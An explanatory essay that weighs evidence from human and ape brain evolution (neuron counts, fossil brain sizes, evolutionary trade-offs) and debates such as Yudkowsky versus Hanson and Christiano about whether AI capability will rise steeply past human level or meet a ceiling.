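# Does the gap between human and animal intelligence point to a ceiling near human level?

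## The gap and what people infer from it

No other living species comes close to humans in general intelligence, and none has science, writing or cities. Chimpanzees and bonobos, the nearest living relatives of humans, use tools and keep track of allies and rivals, but none is known to have learned algebra. The gap is the absence of any living species with intelligence just below that of humans. It interests people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) because, before AI, evolution was the only process that had produced anything with human abilities. If evolution went from ape to human quickly, or stopped at the human level for a reason, AI might do the same. Forecasters have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from the gap, partly because they do not all start from the same facts.

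### Humans and chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees split recently by evolutionary standards. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, assembled nearly complete genomes for six ape species and dated the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* gives an earlier date, about 7 million years ago. Some disagreement is expected, because geneticists estimate the date by counting DNA differences and converting them into years, and they have to allow for stretches of DNA that were already diverging before the ancestral population divided. Six to seven million years is a fair summary, though perhaps a little high. That is roughly a quarter of a million generations, at 25 years each, and little more than 1 percent of the time that animals with backbones have existed.

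Over that period, brain size in the human line roughly tripled. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives about 450 cubic centimetres for *Australopithecus*, an early member of the human line whose brain was about the size of a great ape's, and 1,350 to 1,500 for modern humans and Neanderthals. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* puts the human brain at three times the size of a great ape's. The ratio is somewhat higher by weight. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *In the Light of Evolution*, gives about 1.5 kilograms for a human brain and 400 grams for a chimpanzee's.

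The usual neuron counts, 86 billion against 28 billion, also give a ratio of about three, but they are less certain than they look. SAPIENS's *How Human Smarts Evolved* describes Herculano-Houzel's method: she mashed brain tissue into a soup that left the cell nuclei whole, stained the nuclei that belonged to neurons, counted a sample under a microscope and multiplied up. The human average comes from four male brains. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) gives their mean as 86.1 billion and the standard deviation as 8.1 billion. With so small a sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true average runs from 73 to 99 billion. A second group, led by Roberto Lent, used the same technique on five female brains and got a mean of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference. *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion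 neurons* (Lent, 2025) still defends the familiar figure.

Herculano-Houzel predicted the chimpanzee's 28 billion neurons, rather than counting them, using a rule she had found in other primates, whose neurons increase almost in proportion to brain mass. The threefold ratio in neurons therefore mostly follows from the threefold ratio in brain size, and should not count as a second piece of evidence. Dividing the human estimates by 28 billion gives ratios from about 2.2 to 3.5. That range is wide, but I doubt any of the arguments about AI depends on a more precise ratio.

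Brain size alone does not explain why humans are more intelligent than other animals, since elephants and whales have larger brains. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* (Franchini and Pollard, 2015) reports that the elephant has about 251 billion neurons, but only 5.6 billion of them are in the cortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of perception and planning. Humans have about 17 billion neurons there, roughly a fifth of their total. Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with the number of neurons expected for its size. Franchini and Pollard put more weight on organisation, and point to differences between humans and chimpanzees in the long-range connections of the cortex. The disagreement matters for forecasting because AI developers can buy more of what they already have, but someone has to discover a new way to organise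 it.

### Three separate observations

The gap concerns only what lies below humans, and only among species alive today. Several extinct hominins had brains larger than a chimpanzee's but smaller than a modern human's, and Neanderthals, who died out about 40,000 years ago, had brains as large as ours.

A separate observation is that no species is more intelligent than humans. Some species has to be the most intelligent, whatever the limits on intelligence are, so this is evidence of a limit only with a further premise, for example that evolution had ample time and selection pressure to produce greater intelligence but did not.

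Another claim is that human brains have not grown much for some 300,000 years. In *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, researchers scanned the braincases of 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils and found that brain size 300,000 years ago already fell within today's range. Brain shape kept changing and reached its present form only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined measurements of 233 hominin fossils from fourteen earlier studies. He found that brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, stopped growing until 700,000 years ago, and then grew again until about 10,000 years ago, after which it shrank slightly.

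That last stretch of growth may be compatible with 300,000 years of unchanged brain size, though the two findings seem to conflict. Gingerich sorted the fossils into bins of 100,000 years along a broad lineage, so much of the late growth may have come before *Homo sapiens* appeared. Early brains can also fall within today's range but be somewhat smaller on average. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) re-examined the skulls behind a claim by DeSilva and colleagues that human brains shrank about 3,000 years ago, and found no such change. Brain size, Villmoare said in Neuroscience News' *No, the Human Brain Did Not Shrink 3,000 Years Ago*, "has not changed in 30,000 years, and probably not in 300,000 years". The two groups still disagree about the shrinkage.

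"Not much growth" is therefore fair, but "no growth" is too strong. Both describe brain size and shouldn't be read as claims about intelligence, partly because brain shape changed later and partly because people went from stone tools to writing and astronomy with brains of about the same size.

Some of these three observations could be true without the others. If Neanderthals had survived, there might be no gap, but humans might still be at the top with brains that had stopped growing. If human brains were still growing quickly, the gap would be just as wide, but hardly anyone would suspect a limit. An argument based on one of the three is therefore not automatically supported by the other two.

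### Four conclusions from the same facts

Some people infer that intelligence rises steeply near the human level. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a forum essay, gives the usual evidence that ancestors no more capable than chimpanzees evolved, in a geologically short time, into a species with language, art and science. Brain size tripled, and ability seems to have grown by far more than that. If a modest further increase produced an equally large gain, an AI system that reached the human level would soon surpass it.

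Someone who looks instead at the top of the record might conclude that humans are near a ceiling. Brains in the human line grew, on and off, for two million years, then more or less stopped growing, and no other species has surpassed human intelligence. On this view, the next step up is much harder than the last, and AI might slow down at about the same point as evolution did.

A third group thinks the selection pressure changed. Selection pressure is how strongly evolution favours a trait because of its effect on the number of surviving offspring. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument in his essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarises and disputes. For most animals, most of the time, greater intelligence was not what led to more offspring in their present environment. If the pressure towards intelligence became strong only late, and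 in one lineage, we would expect a sudden rise even if intelligence improves smoothly with effort. AI developers aim at capability from the start, so their progress should look more gradual.

The remaining conclusion is that the evolutionary record provides almost no evidence about AI. A commenter on the forum essay draws this conclusion from Christiano's own premises that evolution began to select for intelligence late and then made fairly fast progress. Others draw it from the fact that human-level intelligence has evolved once, on one planet, and that only a species that had it could ask the question. The essay itself reaches a similar conclusion. It treats evolution as weak evidence for sudden jumps and holds that a forecast has to depend almost entirely on what people know about intelligence itself.

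### What a ceiling would limit

A ceiling is a level that intelligence cannot pass, or can pass only at fast-rising cost. The word covers at least three different claims.

A ceiling can mean a limit on what brains can do. Brains consist of living cells that need blood, space and wiring, and some brain designs reach a size limit sooner than others. In rodents, neurons get larger as brains do, because each cell has to grow longer connections. According to SAPIENS, a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain of about 35 kilograms and would be unable to walk. Primates kept most of their neurons small and most of their connections local, so they avoided this limit, though they presumably face others.

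A ceiling can also mean a limit on what evolution will produce. A larger brain might work well and still never evolve because of the energy it needs. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so ten billion more would use 60. If the added intelligence did not help an animal raise more offspring than it could by using the same energy for growth, fighting disease or producing milk, selection would work against the larger brain. Brain size would then stop increasing, but we could not infer from this how intelligent a larger brain would have been.

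A ceiling can also mean a limit on any mind, whatever it is made of and however it arose. Perhaps the problems worth solving get harder so quickly that extra thinking helps less and less. In weather forecasting, for example, errors in the starting measurements grow so fast that no amount of intelligence makes a detailed forecast possible more than a few weeks ahead. If most of the problems we use intelligence for were like that, a far better thinker than a human would achieve little more than a human does.

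Only a limit on any mind would directly apply to AI. The size of the birth canal and the energy in an animal's diet don't constrain a data centre, and its owners pay for ability for reasons unrelated to reproduction. Some limits on brains do come from physics that also applies to computers, such as the time signals take to travel, but there is no reason to expect those limits to fall at the same level of ability. The fossil record would look much the same whether skulls stopped growing because of a limit on any mind, because of food or anatomy, or because greater ability no longer led to more surviving children. Anyone who argues from that record to a ceiling for AI has to give some reason to think the cause was a limit on any mind.

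### Human level, takeoff and warning

"Human level" means performance about equal to that of people, either on one task or across most cognitive work. The two are very different, since chess programs passed human level at chess decades ago but could do nothing else. Even on a single task, human level covers a wide band of performance, from weak beginners to the best champions, called the human range.

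Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability across most cognitive work to far beyond it. "Fast" and "slow" describe how long that takes. Fast often means months and slow means years, so even a slow takeoff would be quick by the standards of most institutions. "Discontinuous" doesn't refer to duration, but to a jump well above what people would have expected from the earlier trend. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues, with some justification, that writers use these words to mean different things.

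The length of the takeoff matters because it determines how much warning people would have before AI far exceeds them. If progress is slow enough, they can study one generation of systems, find out what goes wrong and prepare for the next. In a fast takeoff, they would have only a short time to study systems of about human ability, and precautions that worked on those might be their only preparation for much stronger ones. If progress were discontinuous, they might not have even that preparation, since the earlier systems might give no sign of what was coming.

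We can't predict how quickly AI will improve from the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. The amount of ability that each increase in brain size added might carry over to AI, but to convert that into months or years, we would also need to know how quickly developers increase whatever corresponds to brain size in AI. Suppose, for illustration, that one tripling takes a system from chimpanzee to human ability and the next takes it as far again. People would have a year's warning if developers tripled their systems every year, and ten years' warning if each tripling took a decade. If humans are close to a limit on any mind, the second tripling would add very little ability, and AI would stay near the human level however fast the systems grew.

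## The case that intelligence rises steeply near human level

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the next increase in intelligence beyond the human level could easily add as much ability as the last one did. His main evidence is that a small genetic change and a few million years separate humans, who have landed on the Moon, from ancestors about as capable as chimpanzees.

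Yudkowsky made the case in a November 2008 blog post, "Surprised by Brains", during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the debate. The post is a dialogue between two observers who have watched the universe up to the arrival of humans but have never seen intelligence at work. The Skeptic knows that evolution takes hundreds of thousands of years to produce a complex adaptation, and sees no reason why brains should be faster. He also argues that because chimpanzees share 95 percent of their genome with humans, they should be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. The Believer expects brains to work about a thousand times faster than evolution. Even the Believer's boldest forecast is that, a billion years from now, brains might design a machine with a thousand parts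 in only ten years.

The joke depends on hindsight, and someone could write a similar dialogue about a technology that came to nothing. Still, the dialogue is right that an observer who extrapolated from everything before humans would have been badly wrong about them. The Believer can't explain why a small change in brains should matter so much, but offers several guesses, including that learning compounds during childhood and that one missing component had been holding back all the others.

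In a post the next day, Yudkowsky guessed that modelling other minds had led to better self-modelling, which made language possible, which led to politics and so to stronger selection for outwitting rivals. In his account, this chain never started in chimpanzees. Such a chain could look like a jump in the record even if evolution had not sped up. He acknowledged that the evidence was limited to "a sample size of one".

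### The premises

Forecasters sometimes call this the hominid variation argument. In full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans have been far more successful than their relatives. This is observed, if success means numbers, geographical range and technology.
2. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently by evolutionary standards. This is observed too.
3. The difference in success is mainly due to a difference in intelligence. This is assumed.
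4. Evolution favoured intelligence all along, as a means to more offspring. This is assumed, and the argument needs the pressure to have been about as strong before the split as after it.
5. Intelligence therefore rose abruptly in the human line. This follows if the first four premises are true.
6. AI development resembles evolution closely enough for ability to rise in the same way. This is assumed.
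7. AI will therefore improve abruptly too.

The conclusion leaves open where the abrupt rise will come. To place it near human level, premise 6 has to mean that AI will follow a curve of the same shape, with the steep part in the same place. If only the shape is the same, AI might jump while it is still far below humans, or long after it has passed them. Paul Christiano disputes premise 4, replying that evolution was mostly selecting for something else.

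### Returns on larger brains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to infer more from brain growth than its speed. His argument from returns starts with the brain and the rest of the body competing for energy. Selection shifts energy to wherever it adds most to the number of surviving offspring. Each extra unit of energy given to one use usually adds less than the one before, and the shifting stops when the last unit adds about the same everywhere.

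The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19 percent, evolution might keep the saving, leaving a smaller brain that thinks as well as before. Or it might devote more energy to the brain, because each unit now produces more thinking. Yudkowsky would expect the smaller brain if extra thinking were nearly useless, as it might be for a hunter who already outwits every deer, or if extra neurons added hardly any thinking. Since hominin brains grew, he concludes that larger brains must have produced substantially more thinking, and more thinking substantially more offspring. Economists call the same pattern the Jevons paradox, as when lighting becomes more efficient and people use so much more of it that their total spending sometimes goes up.

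Some algebra shows how strong this inference is. Let *E* be the energy the brain uses, *b* the amount of working brain that each unit of energy supports, and *H*(*x*) the reproductive benefit of having an effective amount of brain *x* = *bE*. Selection stops changing *E* when *bH*′(*bE*), the benefit of another unit of energy in the brain, equals the benefit of using that unit elsewhere. A rise in *b* then increases the energy the brain uses only if −*xH*″(*x*)/*H*′(*x*) is below 1. This means that doubling the effective amount of brain must reduce the benefit of a little more brain by less than half.

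The borderline case is a logarithmic benefit, where each doubling of the brain adds the same amount. Brain growth is evidence against returns that poor, but it is compatible with returns that diminish quite a lot, such as a benefit that rises with the square root of brain size. Yudkowsky similarly thinks the record refutes the idea that steady gains in intelligence always need exponentially more hardware, but says we can learn very little from it about the actual size of the returns.

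The inference also assumes that better wiring caused the growth. Brains could have grown without better wiring if food became easier to get, or if cleverer rivals made extra thinking more valuable. Yudkowsky accepts that selection pressure for intelligence probably increased during hominin history. If it did, brains might have kept growing even if each increase in size added less thinking than the one before.

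Yudkowsky also points out that evolution didn't take ten times as long over each successive improvement. The fossils support him, at least for brain size. Gingerich found two periods of brain growth, and the later was only somewhat longer than the earlier. This doesn't explain why growth then stopped, and Yudkowsky concedes that the reproductive benefit of larger brains may have levelled off recently.

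In this version of the argument, brain size matters less than wiring. Yudkowsky reasons that if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, humans would have evolved much sooner, because strong selection can change an organ's size quickly. Among living people, brain size correlates with measured IQ at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition may account for some of that. The mathematician John von Neumann, by reputation one of the cleverest people ever, did not seem to need a brain even twice the normal size.

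Yudkowsky then considers a mind that improves itself. Natural selection acted on hominin brains from outside, and its strength did not depend on how clever they were. He argues that an AI doing AI research would get better at improving itself as it became more capable. He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Whether a reaction grows or dies out depends on *k*, the average number of further atoms that each splitting atom causes to split. At *k* = 0.9994, one split leads to about 1,700 in total before the reaction dies out. At 1.0006, the value Fermi reached, the reaction keeps growing, and in his reactor it doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky expects AI systems either to stall without outside help or to improve rapidly, with few in between.

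Self-improvement could make takeoff fast even if human intelligence had evolved slowly and evenly. The evolutionary record supports this part of the case only by suggesting that large improvements exist and that a process as crude as natural selection can find them. Yudkowsky adds that humans reason so badly, for example when multiplying three-digit numbers in their heads, that much better reasoning must be possible. He knows of no reason why progress should become much harder just past human level.

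### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is a scale of intelligence with a mouse near one end, a chimpanzee further along, and then a village idiot and Einstein almost on top of each other. He thinks the last two belong at nearly the same point, rather than at opposite ends where people usually put them, because all humans have the same kind of brain and almost the same genes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the picture to a wider audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

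If an AI moves along this line at a constant speed, it takes a long time to get from mouse to chimpanzee and hardly any to get from village idiot to Einstein. People would see years of systems that seemed stupid and then suddenly one that seemed brilliant, although progress had not sped up. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed.

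IQ can't triple, because it only measures how a person ranks among other people. The line has the same problem, since calling two points on it close together requires a unit of distance. Chess has such a unit in the Elo system, which converts the chance of winning into a distance between ratings. Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) uses it in a parable about a club player, Mr. Humman, who believes that everyone in the "top tier" of chess, himself included, is about equally good. He gives himself a 40 percent chance against a visiting International Master, Mr. Assi, whose name is a pun on artificial superintelligence. Against a player rated 2,400, that chance implies a rating of 2,330. Humman is far weaker than that, and he loses without understanding how.

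Humman wrongly assumes that players learn the important lessons early and that later ones add little. Anyone can check this against chess ratings, but no such ratings exist for minds in general. Humans are close together when measured by genes or brain size. By scientific output, however, von Neumann may be further from the average person than the average person is from a chimpanzee, because the average person, like the chimpanzee, publishes no research. The picture helps correct the belief that Einstein must be near the top of what is possible, but we can't use it to predict how long AI will spend in the human range. The times that AI systems have taken to cross that range on particular tasks are better evidence.

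### The argument in 2025

Yudkowsky returned to the comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, his colleague at the institute. They argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 1*, the opening chapter, "Humanity's Special Power", discusses whether intelligence has a practical ceiling.

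Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement treats the human-chimpanzee gap as a threshold effect, in which a small increase in the same underlying quantity makes a large difference to the result. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they point out that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and that humans have no special module for engineering. They say the main difference in gross anatomy is that human brains are three or four times larger. In *Is “human-level intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, they compare this jump in ability to a dam breaking, and note that chimpanzees don't write at all, not even bad scientific papers.

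The emphasis on size is a little surprising, because Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that we can learn very little from the size difference, since most of the difference was probably in the algorithms. The two statements can both be true, since changes in wiring may not show up in gross anatomy. But the supplement on its own might lead a reader to expect that a larger computer is enough, while the 2013 paper suggests that developers will need new ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares leave both possibilities open, writing that a model three or four times larger might be enough, or that it might take a new architecture and a decade of research.

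Their claim is weaker than the hominid variation argument. They say that intelligence has at least one threshold, that AI will probably meet thresholds too, and that nobody knows where those are. They also say that their main argument does not depend on a fast takeoff, because AI that overtook humans slowly would be just as dangerous. Thresholds matter to them because people would have less time to react. They compare waiting until AI is slightly better than people at everything to watching early hominins make fire and asking to be woken "when they're halfway to the moon".

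### Hanson's replies

Hanson agreed in 2008 that humans had left chimpanzees far behind, but he doubted that one AI project would leave all the others behind in the same way. Species can hardly exchange genes, so chimpanzees had no way to get the important brain improvements that early humans acquired. Farming and industry, however, spread partly by imitation. Hanson argued that this was why the first farmers and the first industrialists gained much less over their neighbours than the first humans gained over other apes. He asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from reaching the rest.

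Yudkowsky answered that humans could not use the discoveries, since nobody can install an improved cortical algorithm in their own head. Hanson replied that this did not explain why the discoveries wouldn't spread among AIs. Both may be right, because discoveries could spread freely among AIs, so that none got far ahead of the others, while humans fell behind them all. Hanson's objection is therefore strong against the idea of a single dominant AI but weak against the claim that intelligence rises steeply.

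Hanson also doubted that a few deep insights could produce a sudden advantage. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. If this kind of loop could keep accelerating, the team seemed well placed to start one, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky rejected the comparison because a computer mouse is not much like a larger prefrontal cortex, and Engelbart's researchers still had ordinary brains.

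Hanson preferred to forecast from earlier accelerations, and this method also led him to expect rapid change. He counted four accelerations: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. In a post that *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quotes, he estimated that the next transition would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to month. Yudkowsky objected that everyone who uses this method picks a different set of past cases and gets a different answer. Besides, all the measured growth since farming came from human brains of roughly fixed size and speed, so the pattern might not hold once brains improved.

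Hanson thought people should test new theories on familiar cases before relying on them for unfamiliar ones. That seems reasonable, and Yudkowsky could not meet this standard, as he admitted that his model gave only vague qualitative predictions. But Hanson had only four cases himself, and only two of them involved any change in brains.

### From success to intelligence

Premise 3 attributes most of human success to intelligence. Other possible causes are that humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and can pass on what they learn. Yudkowsky recognizes in the 2013 paper that the more of the difference we attribute to population or writing, the less we can attribute to better brains.

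Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, attributes most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees to what people can pass on. He lists symbolic language as the first difference between the two species, and calls the difference in technology "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, similarly tie human achievement to large communities of knowledge, which language, especially writing, made possible. If they are right, humans gained a great deal by starting to accumulate knowledge, and an AI cannot repeat that gain because it begins with what humans have already written down.

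A calculation based on an example of Yudkowsky's shows how this could work. It assumes that a society's achievements depend on the largest amount of thinking its members can combine. If nobody can pass anything on, a hundred million individuals achieve no more than one of them could. A thousand individuals who pass on 1 percent of their thinking achieve ten times as much as one individual. A thousand who pass on everything achieve a thousandth as much as a hundred million who pass on 1 percent. On these assumptions, a population of a hundred million gains more, proportionally, by going from passing on nothing to passing on 1 percent than by going from 1 percent to everything.

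Yudkowsky replies that communication and intelligence depend on each other. Chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. He also argues that humans may have only just begun to accumulate knowledge efficiently. AIs could copy whole skills, or run thousands of copies of their best researcher. He adds that the printing press seems to have raised returns by more than speech or writing had, although it should have been a minor refinement if starting to accumulate knowledge were all that mattered.

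The reply about linear algebra is convincing: individual humans do seem able to learn things that no chimpanzee can, so better brains must explain part of the gap. But the most dramatic examples don't show how large that part is. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that nobody has found evidence of *Homo erectus* trying to build nuclear reactors. *Homo sapiens* built none either for some 300,000 years, with brains of about the present size. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, they argue that human intelligence must be very general because brains that evolved to chip handaxes later invented reactors. That is good evidence of generality, but it also means that most of the progress from handaxes to reactors happened without any great change in the brain, so we can't attribute that progress to brain growth.

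Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept the consequence for AI. They note that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the beginning. They suggest that other missing pieces, such as long-term memory, might act as thresholds instead. That is possible, but the chimpanzee comparison doesn't particularly support it.

### From evolutionary time to engineering effort

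To base a forecast on the six or seven million years since the split, we need a way to convert evolutionary time into AI developers' work. Alexander tries the simplest conversion, which scales one history to the length of the other. If evolution began in earnest 500 million years ago and AI research in 1955, the whole period since the split from chimpanzees corresponds to about one year of AI history. He rightly calls the comparison very unlikely and forced. It assumes that the effort going into intelligence was constant throughout each history, but AI developers have spent far more in recent years than they did in the 1950s.

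Yudkowsky tries to avoid an exchange rate by reasoning about evolution. He says natural selection worked in much the same way throughout mammalian history, so if gains came faster towards the end, they must have become easier to find. This argument assumes that the pressure for intelligence in particular stayed roughly constant, which he himself thinks is unlikely. He also says that the difficulty of improving a mind almost certainly differs between evolution, human engineers and an AI. In the later exchange with Christiano that Alexander describes, Yudkowsky conceded that generality should develop at least somewhat differently when developers aim for it. Alexander came away thinking that the chimpanzee example should not carry much weight.

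Alexander, summarising Yudkowsky, says that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, though by the figures given earlier the second increase was closer to a tripling. Only the second increase produced a species that could build spaceships. AI models have grown much faster than brains did. Yudkowsky and Soares say that OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and cite an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, released four years later. These figures imply that model size tripled every seven or eight months.

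If every tripling of a model's parameters produced a gain as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, GPT-4 would have been more than six such gains ahead of GPT-2. It was much better, but by far less than that. Parameters may be a poor equivalent for neurons. If they aren't, extra size must increase intelligence this steeply only when something else is already in place, which is roughly what Yudkowsky believes. Developers would then need to know what that something was in humans, and he and Soares say that nobody does.

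## The case for a ceiling near human level

Someone might explain why human intelligence stopped rising even if nobody knows what took it so far past that of chimpanzees. No living species is more intelligent than humans, and human brains have hardly grown for some 300,000 years. James Miles, who writes about evolutionary theory, thinks culture ended the selection for intelligence. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig point to trade-offs between mental abilities. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI on internet forums, thinks a larger brain would have had too little to learn from. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of AI safety research, offers no explanation, but thinks the halt limits how steeply intelligence can rise.

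### Culture and the end of selection

In the 2024 magazine article *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, Miles argues that evolution meets two ceilings. The lower one arises because cleverer primates are better at cheating one another, which breaks up their groups and keeps them small. Baboon groups reach a couple of hundred, but chimpanzee groups rarely exceed a hundred. Miles thinks that writing, scholarship and advanced thought need a division of labour among far more individuals than that. Social insects divide labour on that scale, but only with behaviour largely fixed by their genes. Naked mole-rats, mammals with more flexible behaviour, live in colonies of up to about 300, and the queen usually attacks and kills her rivals.

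In Miles's account, only one species out of more than a billion escaped, when human brains became complex enough for shared ideas to hold large groups of strangers together. He argues that natural selection then had nothing left to act on, because culture had replaced genes in keeping groups together. Intelligence therefore stayed at the level it had reached when culture took over, which is his upper ceiling. He expects the same everywhere in the universe, so aliens would have an average IQ of about 100, even if their technology were much better than ours.

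Miles attributes much of this to the biologist John Maynard Smith. Miles's source is *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a 1995 book that Maynard Smith wrote with Eörs Szathmáry, whom Miles does not mention. The book lists eight great changes in the history of life, including the origin of chromosomes and of sex. The eighth is the change from primate societies to human societies with language, according to *The evolution of information in the major transitions* (Jablonka and Lamb, 2006). All eight changed how living things store, transmit or interpret information, and *The major evolutionary transitions* (Szathmáry and Maynard Smith, 1995) describes them in much the same way. A new way of passing on information could be very important without setting any maximum for intelligence.

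The list would be an odd basis for a theory of intelligence because it leaves out the nervous system. In *Major Transitions Minor*, a 1999 review of the two biologists' popular version of the book, Shalizi reports that they did not feel competent to cover the subject. Jablonka and Lamb think this was a serious omission and add the nervous system as a further transition. Shalizi also notes that the two biologists wanted to explain every transition by gradual steps, each useful at the time. That is hard to reconcile with Miles's claim that Maynard Smith had worked out that human intelligence must come from a discontinuity. Miles did take the importance of language from Maynard Smith, along with the idea of behaviour that stays stable because no rival behaviour can spread, but the two ceilings seem to be Miles's own.

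His weakest claim is that culture leaves selection nothing to act on. Selection continues as long as inherited differences affect how many children survive, and culture mostly changes which differences matter. For example, when some peoples began to keep cattle, genes that let adults digest milk spread among them. The timing is also wrong. Hominins were making stone tools before their brains did most of their growing, so early culture did not stop that growth. Towns and other groups of many thousands appeared only in the last 10,000 years or so, long after brains had reached about their present size. If large groups had ended selection for intelligence, brains should have kept growing until much later.

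Other researchers think human intelligence could have evolved without a one-in-a-billion event. In *The Cognitive Niche*, Pinker (2010) argues that intelligence, social life and language evolved together, and that ordinary natural selection can account for abstract thought. He says geneticists could in principle test this by looking for statistical signs of selection in the human genome.

If Miles were right, the ceiling would apply only to evolution. He says that humans are the most intelligent beings the universe can produce naturally, but he does not predict that AI will stall at the same level. He worries that AI developers will copy evolution too closely and produce minds without compassion. An AI company can keep selecting for ability regardless of what holds human societies together.

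### Trade-offs between abilities

In 2011 Hills and Hertwig asked why people haven't already evolved better memory and attention if these are so useful. Some of the changes look easy for evolution to make. In mice, extra receptors of one kind in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, improve learning, but no natural population seems to have them. Hills and Hertwig concluded that increasing an ability often harms either performance on the task at hand or some other ability. They were writing about drugs meant to improve healthy people's thinking, not forecasting AI.

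Their first kind of trade-off is easiest to see in attention. Suppose that a task yields a total benefit of *F*(*t*) after *t* seconds, that each further second adds less, and that switching to another task takes *T* seconds. The average benefit per second is *F*(*t*)/(*t* + *T*). This is highest when *F*′(*t*) = *F*(*t*)/(*t* + *T*), so people should move on when another second on the task would add no more than this average.

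Hills and Hertwig illustrate this with *F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−0.6*t*) and a switching time of five seconds. The best moment to switch is after about 2.9 seconds, which gives an average payoff of 0.104 per second. Someone who switches after one second gets only 0.075, and someone who switches after ten gets 0.067. Performance therefore rises and then falls as time on the task increases. A drug that makes people concentrate for longer should help those who switch too soon and harm those already near the peak.

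Drug trials have found something like this. In one, modafinil, which keeps people awake and alert, helped participants with lower IQs perform better but not those with higher IQs. In another, which used a word-association puzzle, amphetamine helped people who had been doing badly but hurt the performance of those who had been doing well.

The other kind of trade-off is a side effect on a different ability. High doses of caffeine can make people anxious and clumsy. Solomon Shereshevskii, a Russian whose memory seemed to have no limit, complained that he could not remember faces, because every change of expression looked new to him. People with a large working memory, who usually do well on tests, often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are ignoring. Hills and Hertwig also repeat a hypothesis that selection for intelligence among Ashkenazi Jews made Tay-Sachs and related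 diseases more common. This example is much weaker, because chance in a small founding population could explain those diseases.

If each ability has diminishing returns and evolution has already found the best balance, a further gain in one will cost more than it brings. But "best" here means best for leaving offspring in the conditions our ancestors lived in. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, suggest asking of any proposed improvement why we did not evolve it already. Bostrom and Sandberg, in *The Wisdom of Nature*, had proposed the same test in 2009, two years before Hills and Hertwig's article. It has three kinds of good answer:

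- Conditions have changed. Food is now plentiful in rich countries, for example, and surgeons can deliver babies with large heads.
- Evolution could not have produced the improvement, because it lacked a tool or material that engineers have.
- People want something other than the largest number of descendants.

Bostrom and his colleagues were considering changes to human beings. It seems reasonable to extend their three answers to AI, where they all apply more strongly. Diet and reproduction do not limit a data centre, and its builders can use materials that no cell can make.

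We can also infer little from an inverted U about how well a mind could perform. If a faster mind did everything in the attention example at twice the speed, including switching, its best payoff would double to 0.209 per second. The curve would still be an inverted U, with a higher peak. Hills and Hertwig deny that the human mind is the best possible design, although they think an improvement in every ability at once is extremely unlikely. Their evidence supports a limit on what evolution will produce, and perhaps on what a drug can do for a brain wired like ours.

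### Large brains and one lifetime of experience

Cannell regards the human brain as a standard primate brain that evolution made larger and gave a longer childhood, and he credits language with most of what makes humans special. He thinks further growth would have added little, for two reasons. Elephants and whales have bodies that could carry much larger brains than ours, but their neuron counts levelled off within about a factor of ten of the human count. He also thinks the human brain is already too large for the data a person takes in during a lifetime.

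Separate lineages that level off at about the same point are the right sort of evidence for a limit, but these lineages levelled off in number of neurons. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans but have built nothing like a civilisation, so a shared limit on neuron counts can't explain why intelligence stopped at the human level in particular. Cannell's emphasis on language implies much the same.

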